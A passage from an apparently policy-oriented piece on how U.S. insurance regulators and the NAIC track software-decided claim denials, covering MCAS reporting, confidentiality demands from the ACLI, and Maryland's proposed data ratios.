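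An inexpensive improvement would be to count claims decided by software separately from those decided by people. Homeowners and auto insurers currently report in MCAS only whether they use digital claim settlement. ACLI warns that adding new data fields to older systems takes a long time. But insurers need these records anyway, because an insurer that can't count its software's denials would also struggle to carry out a look-back review.

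ACLI says that differences between states' confidentiality laws make companies less candid, and it wants uniform protection for trade secrets, internal audits and examiners' working papers. Hilton reports that industry representatives were particularly concerned about information they share outside formal examinations. Uniform rules could make insurers more willing to hand over logs and failed tests, but the rules should still let regulators tell the homeowners on a look-back list that a fault affected them.

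Changes to the data have been slow. In July, Maryland's representative proposed three new lawsuit ratios, but no other state seconded the motion. Maryland had also suggested ratios using data on digital claims. The NAIC's new system for collecting the annual statement won't be complete until insurers file their 2028 data in 2029, so for the next few years the earliest warning of a faulty program will usually have to come from the insurer's own monitoring.
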